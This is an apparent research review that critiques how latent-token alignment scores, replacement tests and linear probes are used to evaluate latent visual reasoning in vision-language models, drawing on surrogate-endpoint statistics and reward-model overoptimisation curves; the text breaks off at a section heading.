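FID measures image quality as a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. After 500,000 steps, the generator scored 14.8 without alignment and 7.5 with REPA throughout. With a stronger version of REPA that also aligned attention maps, it scored 8.1 when alignment stayed on and 5.3 when alignment stopped at step 250,000.

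The intermediate results make this weaker evidence that alignment becomes harmful than it first appears. At step 400,000, the run with the stronger loss always on scored 5.5, and it then worsened to 8.1. A run that dropped the loss at that step also worsened, from 5.5 to 7.4, so most of the decline occurred even without the alignment loss. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also mention oscillation after step 250,000. With swings this large, the size of the benefit from dropping the loss is uncertain.

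The generator did better with REPA than without it, despite the opposed gradients. With REPA it scored 5.9 after 4 million steps, which is better than the plain generator's 8.6 after 7 million. A negative gradient cosine is a reason to consider removing the loss at that point in training, but it doesn't mean the loss was unhelpful earlier.

For reasoning models, the nearest evidence comes from varying the weight on an auxiliary loss. Pham and Ngo (2025), in *Multimodal Chain of Continuous Thought for Latent-Space Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a small model, MCOUT, that feeds its last hidden state back to itself five times before it answers. Their auxiliary loss is a language-modelling loss on each of these "thoughts", so there are no oracle latents to match. They tested it on science questions (ScienceQA) and college-level questions (MMMU):

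| Weight per thought | ScienceQA (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No latent thoughts | 56.17 | 25.44 |
| 0 | 58.12 | 27.41 |
| 0.3 | 58.60 | 27.53 |
| 0.5 | 57.56 | 26.44 |
| 0.8 | 57.52 | 25.90 |

An intermediate weight works best on both benchmarks, as in the two-parameter model after 200 steps. This weight is larger than it looks because it applies to each of five auxiliary losses. At 0.3, their combined weight is already 1.5, compared with 1 for the answer loss.

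Pham and Ngo suggest that larger weights put too much emphasis on the intermediate thoughts and disrupt the final output. That is plausible, but they didn't measure gradients, and the effects are small. On MMMU's 900 validation questions, the model with a weight of 0.3 answered one more question correctly than the model with a weight of zero, and about 15 more than the model with a weight of 0.8. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and all the scores are close to chance. Even the model with the largest weight did better than the one with no latent thoughts.

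Zhang and colleagues do not report gradient angles for their five models, but D-LVR provides an indirect test of whether the two losses conflict. If they had been in serious conflict by the time D-LVR dropped the alignment loss, its accuracy should have improved afterward, but it did not. The losses could still conflict later in training, or only in the progressive models. Dropping the alignment terms partway through training a progressive model would have been a more useful comparison, because the progressive models were the ones that lost accuracy.

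### Treatments that improve the surrogate and harm the patient

Medical researchers encountered proxy inversion long before machine learning researchers did. A trial that waits for deaths or strokes takes years, so researchers often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they expect to predict the outcome. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes how a treatment can improve the surrogate yet make the outcome worse, even when the two are strongly and positively correlated. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

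The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, and it seemed reasonable that they would also save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs. The drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to the drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients for whom the treatment had worked, as judged by the surrogate.

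After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo (3.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death was 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these events among patients taking the drugs and 9 among those taking placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

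A linear model shows how such a result can arise. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, S the surrogate, U the natural variation between patients, and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both S and Y:

S = 10 + 2T + U

Y = 0.5S − 1.5T

Treatment raises the surrogate by 2, which raises the outcome by 2 × 0.5 = 1. It also lowers the outcome by 1.5 through another route, so the total effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. An average untreated patient has a surrogate of 10 and an outcome of 5, and an average treated patient has 12 and 4.5. Within each group, patients with a higher surrogate do better. If half the patients are treated and the surrogate has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, surrogate and outcome correlate at +0.32 across all patients. Someone who saw only that correlation and the treatment's effect on the surrogate would recommend the treatment.

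A treatment can raise a surrogate and worsen the outcome even if it affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that this paradox can occur even when raising the surrogate improves outcomes on average. Suppose that in 80% of patients the treatment raises the surrogate by 2, but the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. In the other 20%, the treatment lowers the surrogate by 1, and each unit of the surrogate improves the outcome by 5. On average, the treatment raises the surrogate by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, and a unit of the surrogate improves the outcome by 0.2 × 5 = 1. But the treatment changes the average outcome by 0.2 × (−1) × 5 = −1, because it lowers the surrogate in the only patients whose outcomes depend on it.

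Confounding can also make a proxy misleading. If severe disease causes both premature beats and sudden death, the beats will predict death even if suppressing them does nothing. A drug that suppresses them would then be harmful overall if it had any harmful side effect. CAST showed that the two drugs killed patients, but it could not show which of these structures was responsible. Statisticians are still working on the problem. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists results from the past two decades, including a 2021 method for bounding the proportion of people who could be harmed despite a favourable surrogate result.

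In the five-model experiment, the treatment is the switch from a single-block to a progressive design, the surrogate is the cosine, and the outcome is accuracy. From LVR to P-LVR-2, the cosine rises by 0.222 and V*Bench accuracy falls by 13.1 points. Among the three single-block models, accuracy rises by about 15 points per unit of cosine. If that slope were causal, the higher cosine would raise accuracy by about 3.3 points, and everything else about the progressive design would have to lower it by 16.4. Because the slope comes from only three models, the calculation shows only that alignment itself could be mildly useful while the progressive design does large harm by another route.

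This structure fits the published results better than the constant vector or the conflict of gradients, and it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' view that the loss acts through shared parameters. But the fit is weak evidence, because a model with a free term for "everything else" can fit any case in which the proxy rises and the target falls. Better evidence would identify the route by which the target falls, such as the longer latent sequence or changes to the parameters that handle text.

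The cosines come from Visual CoT, but the accuracy loss comes from other benchmarks. As in the example with two kinds of patient, the progressive models may therefore match their targets better on typical Visual CoT images and worse on the cluttered scenes of V*Bench, where a small detail decides the answer, and no published measurement rules this out.

### Optimising past the peak

In all the cases so far, the proxy and the target differ from the start. People who cite Goodhart's law usually mean a more gradual failure. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. In machine learning, the law usually means that the harder a developer optimises a proxy, the less accurately it measures the target.

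Imperfect measurement alone does not produce an inversion. Suppose that a proxy is the target plus an independent error, and that the target and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Candidates that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy are, on average, 1 point above the mean on the target, and those that score 4 points above are, on average, 2 points above. The target rises only half as much as the proxy, but choosing a higher score still gives a better candidate on average. For the target to fall, optimisation has to find changes that raise the proxy and lower the target.

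In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how this happens with reward models, which are models trained to score outputs. One large reward model played the part of the true preferences, and smaller ones trained on its judgements served as proxies. In one of their set-ups, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The gain in the true score followed the curve

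R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model, a measure of how far optimisation has shifted the distribution of answers. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the model is worse than at the start. The proxy's own score keeps rising throughout.

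For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for illustration, which puts the peak at d = 2:

| Answers per question | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Going from 10 answers to 100 raises both the proxy score and the quality of the result, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the proxy score and lowers the quality. For reinforcement learning, Gao and his co-authors fitted a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), which also rises to a peak and then falls.

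The more recent weight sweeps for latent reasoning, by Pham and Ngo and by Dong and colleagues, have a roughly similar shape, with accuracy peaking at an intermediate weight. They are weaker evidence for over-optimisation than they might seem, because neither reports how far the model moved. In Dong and colleagues' sweep, accuracy also recovers at the largest weight, which doesn't fit a single-peaked curve.

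The same curve can be drawn through the five models, but its fit is no evidence, because a parabola can pass through any three points with different cosines. If LVR and N-LVR count as one point and the two progressive models as another, the parabola through these two points and D-LVR peaks at a cosine of about 0.54. Its rising side depends on D-LVR alone. Cosine also isn't a distance from the original model, which is what d measures.

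If over-optimisation explains the 13-point gap, accuracy within a single run of P-LVR-2 should rise with cosine at first and then fall while cosine keeps rising. Differences between designs can't confound this prediction, because it concerns only one run. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the finished models, so the prediction is untested. Evaluating checkpoints from one run at regular intervals would test it. If accuracy was already low at the first checkpoint and never fell from a peak, over-optimisation would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

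## Replacing the supervised states to see whether the answer depends on them

These explanations leave open whether a model uses the contents of its latent tokens when it answers. If replacing the latents with any other vectors would leave the answer to the umbrella question unchanged, their closeness to their oracles can't determine whether that answer is right. Researchers test this by overwriting the latents in a trained model and asking the same questions again.

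### How the test works

In the first run, the model produces its latents for the street photograph normally and answers "B". The second run uses the same image, question and weights, but the researcher's code replaces each latent with another vector before the model feeds it back to itself. The model then closes the block and answers as usual. The researcher does this for every question in a benchmark and compares the two accuracies. A fall in the second run suggests that the original latents helped, and a rise suggests that they did harm.

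The choice of replacement determines what the comparison shows. Replacing the latents with zeros or random noise removes any information they carried about the umbrella, but it keeps their positions in the sequence, where the model's layers can still gather information from the image. To remove this extra computation too, the researcher can skip the latents by placing the closing marker directly after the opening one.

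Latents from a different question contain plausible information about the wrong picture. A model might read the colour from its latents when they are good and from the image when they are blank. Replacing the latents with zeros would then leave its accuracy unchanged, but latents that show a red umbrella should mislead it. Latent collapse limits this test, because unchanged accuracy after a swap could then mean either that the model ignores its latents or only that they contained nothing specific to the question.

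Replacements unlike anything in training can also break the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tested Mirage on a spatial planning dataset. After its second training stage, the model scored 77.0% with its own latents, 77.2% when every latent was the same fixed vector, and 76.2% when they were noise with the usual mean and spread. With vectors close to zero, it scored 35.5% because it began to repeat itself. The noise contained no more information about the maze than the near-zero vectors did, so testing only the near-zero vectors would have wrongly suggested that Mirage relies heavily on its latents.

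A fall in accuracy after an unfamiliar replacement is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the contents of its latents. Unchanged accuracy is more informative because it shows that the model can do equally well without those contents.

### The five models

Zhang and colleagues replaced the latents in their five models with zeros, added noise of three strengths, and swapped in latents from other V\*Bench questions. The strongest noise was about as large as the variation in the latents themselves. No replacement moved accuracy by more than 4.2 percentage points. On a benchmark of 191 questions, one question is worth 0.52 points, so the results convert to these changes in the number of correct answers:

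| Model | Correct with own latents | Zeros | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 1.0 | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 134 | −5 | −3 | +2 | −2 | +3 |
| N-LVR | 137 | −5 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| D-LVR | 132 | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +4 |
| P-LVR-2 | 106 | 0 | +4 | 0 | −1 | +4 |
| P-LVR-3 | 107 | +4 | +5 | +8 | +6 | +5 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the contrast between LVR and N-LVR, which have almost the same cosine. Swapping raised LVR's score by three questions and lowered N-LVR's by one, and they conclude that LVR's own latents hurt while N-LVR's help. That is a difference of four questions, and drawing different donors moved the swap results by up to a point, or about two questions, although the order of the five models stayed the same. They also write in their introduction that the two models respond in opposite directions to zeroing, but in their results both lose five questions.

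The table is more useful for explaining the inversion. P-LVR-3 did better under every replacement, so its latents may interfere slightly with its answers. But the five gains are not independent, because they share one baseline run, in which the model got two fewer questions right than in its main evaluation. P-LVR-3 trails LVR by 27 questions here, and the best replacement recovers only 8 of them. P-LVR-2 trails by 28, and its best replacement recovers 4. The contents of the progressive models' latents therefore seem to explain only a small part of their lost accuracy.

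The number of latents could still explain more of it, because every replacement kept the full latent block, which is much longer in the progressive models. Skipping the latents would have tested whether the extra positions do harm, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

### Four published methods, and a perfect alignment score

Viveiros and colleagues ran a broader set of replacements on LVR, ILVR, LanteRn and Monet. Instead of swapping the models' own latents, which have largely collapsed, they built oracle latents from a region of an unrelated image. They also supplied the correct oracle latents, to see whether better latents would help. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 3,000 questions from Visual CoT, with LanteRn and Monet shown before and after reinforcement learning (RL):

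| Latents supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | LanteRn + RL | Monet | Monet + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Unrelated region | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |
| Correct oracle | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |

Replacing the latents with the correct oracle latents makes the alignment score perfect by construction. In LVR, this raised the cosine from about 0.47 to 1 and accuracy by four points, but replacing the latents with zeros raised accuracy by three points and skipping them raised it by five. The other models gained between zero and three points from the oracle latents. Within a trained model, the alignment score at inference therefore looks uninformative rather than inverted, because moving the latents all the way to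 their targets did about as much for accuracy as deleting them.

Because unfamiliar replacements can break a model, Viveiros and colleagues set a strict standard and counted a model as relying on its latents only if it did significantly better with them than with every one of the four uninformative replacements. They tested six models on Visual CoT, BLINK and V\*Bench, and none of the 18 combinations met the standard. On the smaller benchmarks, this standard makes it easy to conclude that a model bypasses its latents, since the best of four replacements may score well partly by luck, and 191 or 265 questions are too few to detect a loss of two points. The result on the 3,000 Visual CoT questions is better evidence. The method can also detect reliance, because accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the latents of a model they had trained on images with the relevant region hidden.

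The conclusion that latents have "little to no causal effect" doesn't fit LVR, whose latents appear to do harm. Skipping them led to about 150 more correct answers on the 3,000 Visual CoT questions. It also raised accuracy from 78.1% to 83.7% on GQA, a set of multi-step questions about photographs. On BLINK, replacing them with zeros raised accuracy from 68% to 76%. The significance test couldn't detect this harm because it tested only whether the model's own latents did better.

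ILVR on V\*Bench is a different kind of exception. Skipping the latents cut its accuracy from 63% to 46%, or about 32 fewer correct answers. But accuracy was 65% when the latents were replaced with zeros, 61% with latents from an unrelated region and 60% with noise. ILVR's accuracy apparently depends on having something between the markers, but not on that something carrying information about the image.

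Monet behaves similarly on GQA before reinforcement learning. It scored 70.2% with its own latents and 69.8% with latents from an unrelated region, but only 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% when it skipped the latents. It seems to need vectors of a familiar kind, even if they come from an unrelated region. After reinforcement learning, these changes barely affected the score, and all five results lay between 74.5% and 75.5%.

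On BabyVision, a set of synthetic visual puzzles, Monet did better with its own latents than with any replacement, both before and after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 36.3% with its own latents and at most 31.1% with a replacement. This is poor evidence that the latents are useful, because always choosing the most common option would score 38.5%.

The result can depend on how often the model produces latents and how unfinished answers are handled. ILVR scored exactly 83.9% on GQA in every condition, but it had produced latents for only 1.1% of the questions, so there was almost nothing to replace. When Viveiros and colleagues disturbed the latents of Monet after reinforcement learning, the model sometimes stopped before giving an answer. They added the beginning of a concluding sentence and let the model finish it, because missing answers would otherwise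 have counted as errors and looked like reliance on the latents.

### Markers without latents

If the contents matter so little, the benefit of a latent block must come from something else. *Beyond Visual Memory* tested the contents separately from the markers that open and close the block. It tested ILVR, Monet and a new method, MVH, each at two stages of training. MVH gives its latents targets designed to be informative: ten averages over the image and its regions, and ten features chosen for their relevance to the question.

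The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, over V\*Bench and three other benchmarks of detailed or real-world images. The last column is one of the paper's published differences minus another.

| Model | Contents replaced | Markers zeroed | Whole block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVH | 1.3 | 58.5 | 8.8 |
| MVH + RL | 1.2 | 37.8 | −0.2 |
| ILVR, stage 1 | 0.3 | 65.1 | 12.9 |
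| ILVR, stage 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 11.4 |
| Monet | 2.7 | −0.2 | 5.7 |
| Monet + RL | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Zeroing the markers also caused huge losses because it broke the models. On V\*Bench, in nearly every run, MVH and first-stage ILVR kept opening new latent blocks and never finished. Removing the whole block cleanly lowered their scores by 9 and 13 points, which is a better measure of what the block contributes.

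The most informative test kept the two markers and left nothing between them. The researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly in normal use but missed when they stopped it from opening a latent block, and counted how many it got right with the markers alone. First-stage ILVR got all 724 right. MVH got 98% of 125 questions right on each of two high-resolution benchmarks and 78% of 308 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Across all the MVH and ILVR results, the share ranged from 78% to 100%.

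Monet fits the pattern less well. Before reinforcement learning, it recovered 87% to 90% on three benchmarks, but only 45% of 77 questions on MME-RealWorld-Lite. After reinforcement learning, all four benchmarks together had 61 such questions, too few for reliable percentages.

These percentages leave out the questions that a model gets right only without its latent block. In MVH after reinforcement learning, the block fixed 161 questions, yet removing it left average accuracy practically unchanged, so the block must have spoiled roughly as many. For this model, the markers preserve most of a gain that is close to zero overall.

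Selecting questions that a model missed in one condition also favours near-misses, some of which almost any change would fix. Another experiment in *Beyond Visual Memory* gives a rough idea of how many. The researchers removed the latent block and concentrated the model's attention on random parts of the image while it wrote its answer. This recovered 33% to 42% of the selected questions in three models. Copying the attention pattern from the model's own latent steps recovered 36% to 47%, which was not reliably more. The markers did much better than either, so near-misses alone can't explain their effect.

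The ILVR result in *Beyond Visual Memory* comes from a version of the model retrained on Monet's data. Viveiros and colleagues tested the original checkpoint, which its developers had trained on CoMT, a dataset of step-by-step visual edits, and found a 17-point loss when they left the markers empty. The two results seem to contradict each other, but whether ILVR needs something between its markers may depend more on the training data than on the method.

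*Beyond Visual Memory* also describes a stricter swap, which replaced the hidden states at the latent positions at three depths in the network. If the swapped-in states carried the donor question's answer, the model should sometimes have chosen it. It did so in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, which the paper compares with a chance rate of 25%. That benchmark is too high, because a model that ignores the donor and is right 70% of the time picks any particular one of the three wrong options about 10% of the time. The result is what we would expect if nothing transferred, and the fact that it falls below 25% adds no further evidence.

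Another test is whether the latents are enough without the image. On V\*Bench, MVH scored 84.5% with the image and 22.8% with a blank one. Inserting the latents from the normal run into the blank-image run raised the latter score to 27.6%, or three more correct answers. With only 58 questions, the confidence interval for the share of lost accuracy recovered runs from below zero to 29%.

Li, Chen and colleagues gave Monet its own latents in place of the image and asked it 30 new questions about the objects in the original questions. Monet did worse than models that guessed from the text alone, whereas with the image it scored 76.7%. Both experiments are small, but neither suggests that the latents hold a usable copy of the image's contents.

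### Causal mediation

Li, Chen and colleagues frame such tests as causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The cause X is the image and question, the mediator Z is the latents, and the outcome Y is the answer. The latents can pass on information only if changing X changes Z and changing Z changes Y.

To test the first link, they gave LVR and Monet 100 questions from five datasets and compared the latents at each position. They found the same latent collapse, even across different tasks, and it deepened along each sequence. Within a single response, LVR's latents had converged by the second step and Monet's by about the fifth. To test the second link, they replaced all of Monet's latents with one fixed vector. Monet then answered one more question correctly on V\*Bench, and its accuracy fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two larger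 benchmarks.

The donor swaps directly estimate how much of the image's influence passes through the latents, which testing the links separately doesn't measure. They keep the image and insert the latents that another image produces. The swaps showed almost no influence through the latents.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model called CapImagine to describe the relevant visual details in words instead of producing latents. They then had another language model rewrite these descriptions so that they led to a wrong answer. CapImagine's accuracy on V\*Bench fell from 85.9% to 22.5%, so its answers clearly depend on its text. The comparison exaggerates the difference between text and latents, though, because the altered text supported a specific wrong answer and the fixed vector in Monet didn't support any answer.

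### Answer probabilities and hidden flips

Accuracy changes only when a model switches to a different option. If new latents cut the probability of "blue" from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still correct, but its log-probability falls from −0.11 to −0.51. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (Luo, Dugad and colleagues, 2026) used log-probability, the more sensitive measure, and applied matching changes to latents and text. It tested Mirage, Monet and two related models, SkiLa and CoVT, on 100 examples each.

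They recorded each model's complete response and then deleted its latents, exchanged them with another example's, or shuffled them. In separate runs they did the same to the written reasoning. Each time, the model recalculated the probability of its original answer. Changes to the text were usually more damaging. For Mirage, the researchers fitted a line that predicts the new log-probability from the old one, where a slope of 1 suggests little effect:

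| Change | Slope, latents changed | Slope, text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Exchanged | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Shuffled | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The difference is clear for deletion and shuffling but negligible for exchange. The slope is also an awkward measure, because it would stay at 1 if a change lowered every answer's log-probability by the same amount.

A larger problem is that the text stayed fixed when the latents changed. Suppose the latents encoded that the umbrella is blue, and the model used this to write "the umbrella is blue". Deleting the latents then would hardly affect the answer, because the color is already in the text. The experiment therefore measures only the latents' direct influence on the answer, not any influence through the text.

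Luo and colleagues addressed this by changing the first latent block and letting the model rewrite everything after it. The model, trained with Mirage's recipe, scored 52% in normal use. Changing the latents altered 15% to 17% of its final answers, yet its accuracy did not fall. For example, if six answers out of 100 went from right to wrong, six from wrong to right and four from one wrong option to another, 16 answers would change but the number correct would stay at 52.

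Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't show that latents have no effect on individual answers. Changed answers don't show that the model was using the latents' contents either, because a small disturbance early in a response can change the text that follows. We would also need to know how many answers change after a harmless disturbance, and that figure is missing. A partial substitute is to compare the results with those from a model that Luo and colleagues had trained to depend on its latents. The same changes altered about twice as many of that model's answers, and its accuracy fell by up to nine points.

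Flips also make the small differences among Zhang and colleagues' five models harder to interpret. They published only net changes. If 15% of the 191 answers, or about 29, flipped between right and wrong at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of √29, or about five questions. Every entry in their table would then be compatible with chance, including the gain of eight for P-LVR-3.

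### Effects that remain in the weights

Even if a model doesn't use its latents at inference, training them may have made it better or worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 13-point gap between their designs to such changes in the shared parameters. Replacing latents in a trained model can't test this explanation, because the weights are the same with and without the replacement.

Testing this requires a model trained on the same data without the latents. Li, Chen and colleagues trained one to compare with Monet, using Monet's 125,000 examples but replacing each helper image with a single placeholder token and leaving out the latent supervision. It scored 82.7% on V\*Bench, compared with Monet's 83.3%. Although Monet had also gone through reinforcement learning, the comparison model beat it by 1.5 and 1.3 points on two high-resolution benchmarks and trailed it by 0.8 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite.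 Supervising the latents therefore seems to have added little to Monet, through either the latents or the weights. It could still have mattered in the five-model experiment, which had no such comparison model.

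## Reading the answer from hidden states with linear probes

Replacing the latents barely changed the five models' accuracy, so the latents' contents can't explain most of the 13-point gap between the designs. To find where the answer appears, Zhang and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's frozen hidden states to test what can be read from them. Together with the replacement test, the probes make up PRISM, the pair of diagnostics the researchers propose in place of cosine.

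### Two positions and a gap

For each V\*Bench question, the researchers run the model once and save two vectors of 2,048 numbers each. One is the latent at the end of the latent block. The other is the answer state, the hidden state from which the language-modelling head produces the first token of the answer.

They then fit a logistic regression at each position. For each of the letters A to D, it computes a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers, then converts the four sums into probabilities. If the answer to the umbrella question can be read at the latent, the probe there should give B the highest probability.

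Five-fold cross-validation keeps the training and test questions apart. The researchers divide the 191 questions into five groups with a similar mix of answers, train the probe on four groups (about 153 questions) and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been the test set, then average the five accuracies.

The decodability gap, G, is the probe's accuracy at the answer state minus its accuracy at the latent. The table also includes a third probe, which reads the average hidden state over the words of the question, before the model has produced any latents. All figures except G are percentages:

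| Model | V\*Bench accuracy | Probe, question words | Probe, latent | Probe, answer state | G (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 70.2 | 54.4 | 32.5 | 69.1 | 36.6 |
| N-LVR | 71.7 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 66.0 | 24.1 |
| D-LVR | 69.6 | 62.2 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 31.9 |
| P-LVR-2 | 57.1 | 47.0 | 35.6 | 50.2 | 14.6 |
| P-LVR-3 | 57.1 | 43.9 | 34.6 | 48.7 | 14.1 |

Across the five models, accuracy correlates at +0.98 with the answer-state probe, +0.86 with G and only +0.20 with the latent probe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer forms downstream of the latents. They take this as support for their view that the auxiliary loss acts through shared parameters.

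The question-word probe results don't fit the word "downstream" very well. The probe reads the answer with 44% to 62% accuracy before the first latent exists, and in D-LVR the answer state adds less than three points. Zhang and colleagues use this probe to control for the question's wording, but the image comes before the question in the model's input, so the hidden states of the question's words can already contain visual information. It seems more likely that much of the answer forms before the latents and reaches the answer state without passing through them.

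### A useful latent need not contain the letter

Zhang and colleagues compare the latent probes with a chance level of 25%, which is too low. The correct answer is A for 71 of the questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so a probe that always chose A would score 37.2%. Guessing among the available options also beats 25%, because it is right half the time on the 76 spatial questions. *V\** (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports a score of 36.0% for guessing. Four of the five latent probes do worse than always choosing A. The N-LVR probe does better by about nine questions, which is little more than its standard error. None of the latents therefore shows a clear sign of the answer letter.

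But training did not require the latents to contain the correct letter, because the vision encoder computes the oracle latents without seeing the question or its options. If the options were reordered so that blue became C, the correct letter would change but the oracle latent would not. A latent that matched its oracle perfectly and showed the umbrella clearly could therefore do no better on this probe than a constant vector. The low accuracies rule out latents that contain the finished answer, but the latents may still contain evidence for it. A probe for the umbrella's colour would be a fairer test, as would new questions about the same object, like those Li, Chen and colleagues asked Monet.

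Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found latents that are necessary for the answer without containing all of it. They trained a small text model with CODI, a method that teaches a model to replace written reasoning with latent tokens. In the simplest version of their task, the model receives three numbers and computes

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

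where s₃ is the answer. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, s₂ is 7 and the answer is 29. If the last input were 5 instead, s₂ would still be 7 but the answer would be 36.

Linear probes could read s₂ almost perfectly from the six latents but could not read x₃, which the model brought in separately at the answer position. A probe for the final answer would therefore recover little from the latents. Yet when Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the latents and their two markers, accuracy on questions the model normally got right fell from 100% to 3.8%. Restoring access to the second latent alone brought it back to 97%.

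Nothing suggests that the latents in Zhang and colleagues' models work this way, since replacing them did little harm. The latent probe alone could not have shown this.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, using little from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this, using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. In the control task, each distinct word had the same random tag wherever it appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, but a probe can memorise them and apply them to new sentences containing the same words.

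Selectivity is the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The neural network's high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about the probed model.

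Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Zhang and colleagues follow this method in name, but their control task works differently. They assign a random letter to each question and rerun the cross-validation. Each question appears only once, so memorising the training labels can't help the probe on the test questions, and any probe, however powerful, should score about 25%. The control therefore can't detect memorisation, and selectivity is roughly the probe's accuracy minus a constant. Hewitt and Liang drew the same distinction between labels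 randomised by word and by example. Belinkov (2021), reviewing the method in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that it is unclear how to apply word-level controls to properties of whole sentences.

The reported selectivities are above 25 points at the answer state and below 10 at the latent. N-LVR's latent probe scored 41.9%, so a selectivity below 10 points implies a control accuracy above 31.9%, which is surprisingly high for random letters. The paper doesn't publish the control accuracies.

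Word-level controls have problems too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on such a control, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested otherwise. The control's random tags depend only on which word is present, and the model's hidden states may contain that information, so high control accuracy doesn't have to come from the probe.

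### Why the information bound is zero for the best model

Zhang and colleagues also use the probes to estimate how much information the answer state contains about the correct letter. The mutual information between a representation and the answer Y is

I(rep; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | rep)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and H(Y | rep) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. No predictor can have an expected cross-entropy, CE, below the remaining uncertainty, so

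I(rep; Y) ≥ H(Y) − CE

From the letter counts, the entropy H(Y) is 1.267 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Subtracting the cross-entropy at the answer state, which is 1.151 for LVR and 1.122 for D-LVR, gives lower bounds on mutual information of 0.116 and 0.145. For N-LVR the cross-entropy is 1.307, so the bound is −0.040. Zhang and colleagues report this as zero because mutual information can't be negative. N-LVR is the most accurate of the five models, and its answer-state probe is right 66% of the time.

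The bound is zero because cross-entropy depends on the probe's confidence as well as its choices. Suppose a probe is right on 66% of questions, always gives its chosen letter the same probability, and divides the rest equally among the other three:

| Probability given to the chosen letter | Cross-entropy | Lower bound on information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.31 | 0 |
| 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.925 | 1.31 | 0 |

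All three probes predict the same letters, but only the one with suitable confidence gives a useful bound. A zero bound therefore doesn't mean the state contains no information.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that N-LVR's probe is accurate but uncertain, as in the first row. Overconfidence, as in the last row, fits equally well and seems more likely. The probe has 8,196 parameters and about 153 training questions, so it can easily become overconfident. The progressive models' cross-entropies of 1.954 and 1.935 also point to overconfidence, since a probe that gave every letter 25% would score 1.386. A probe that is right about half the time can score that much worse only if it assigns very high probability to many of its wrong answers. Using separate questions to rescale the probabilities before computing the bound would probably raise the bound.

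### The answer-state probe nearly repeats the accuracy test

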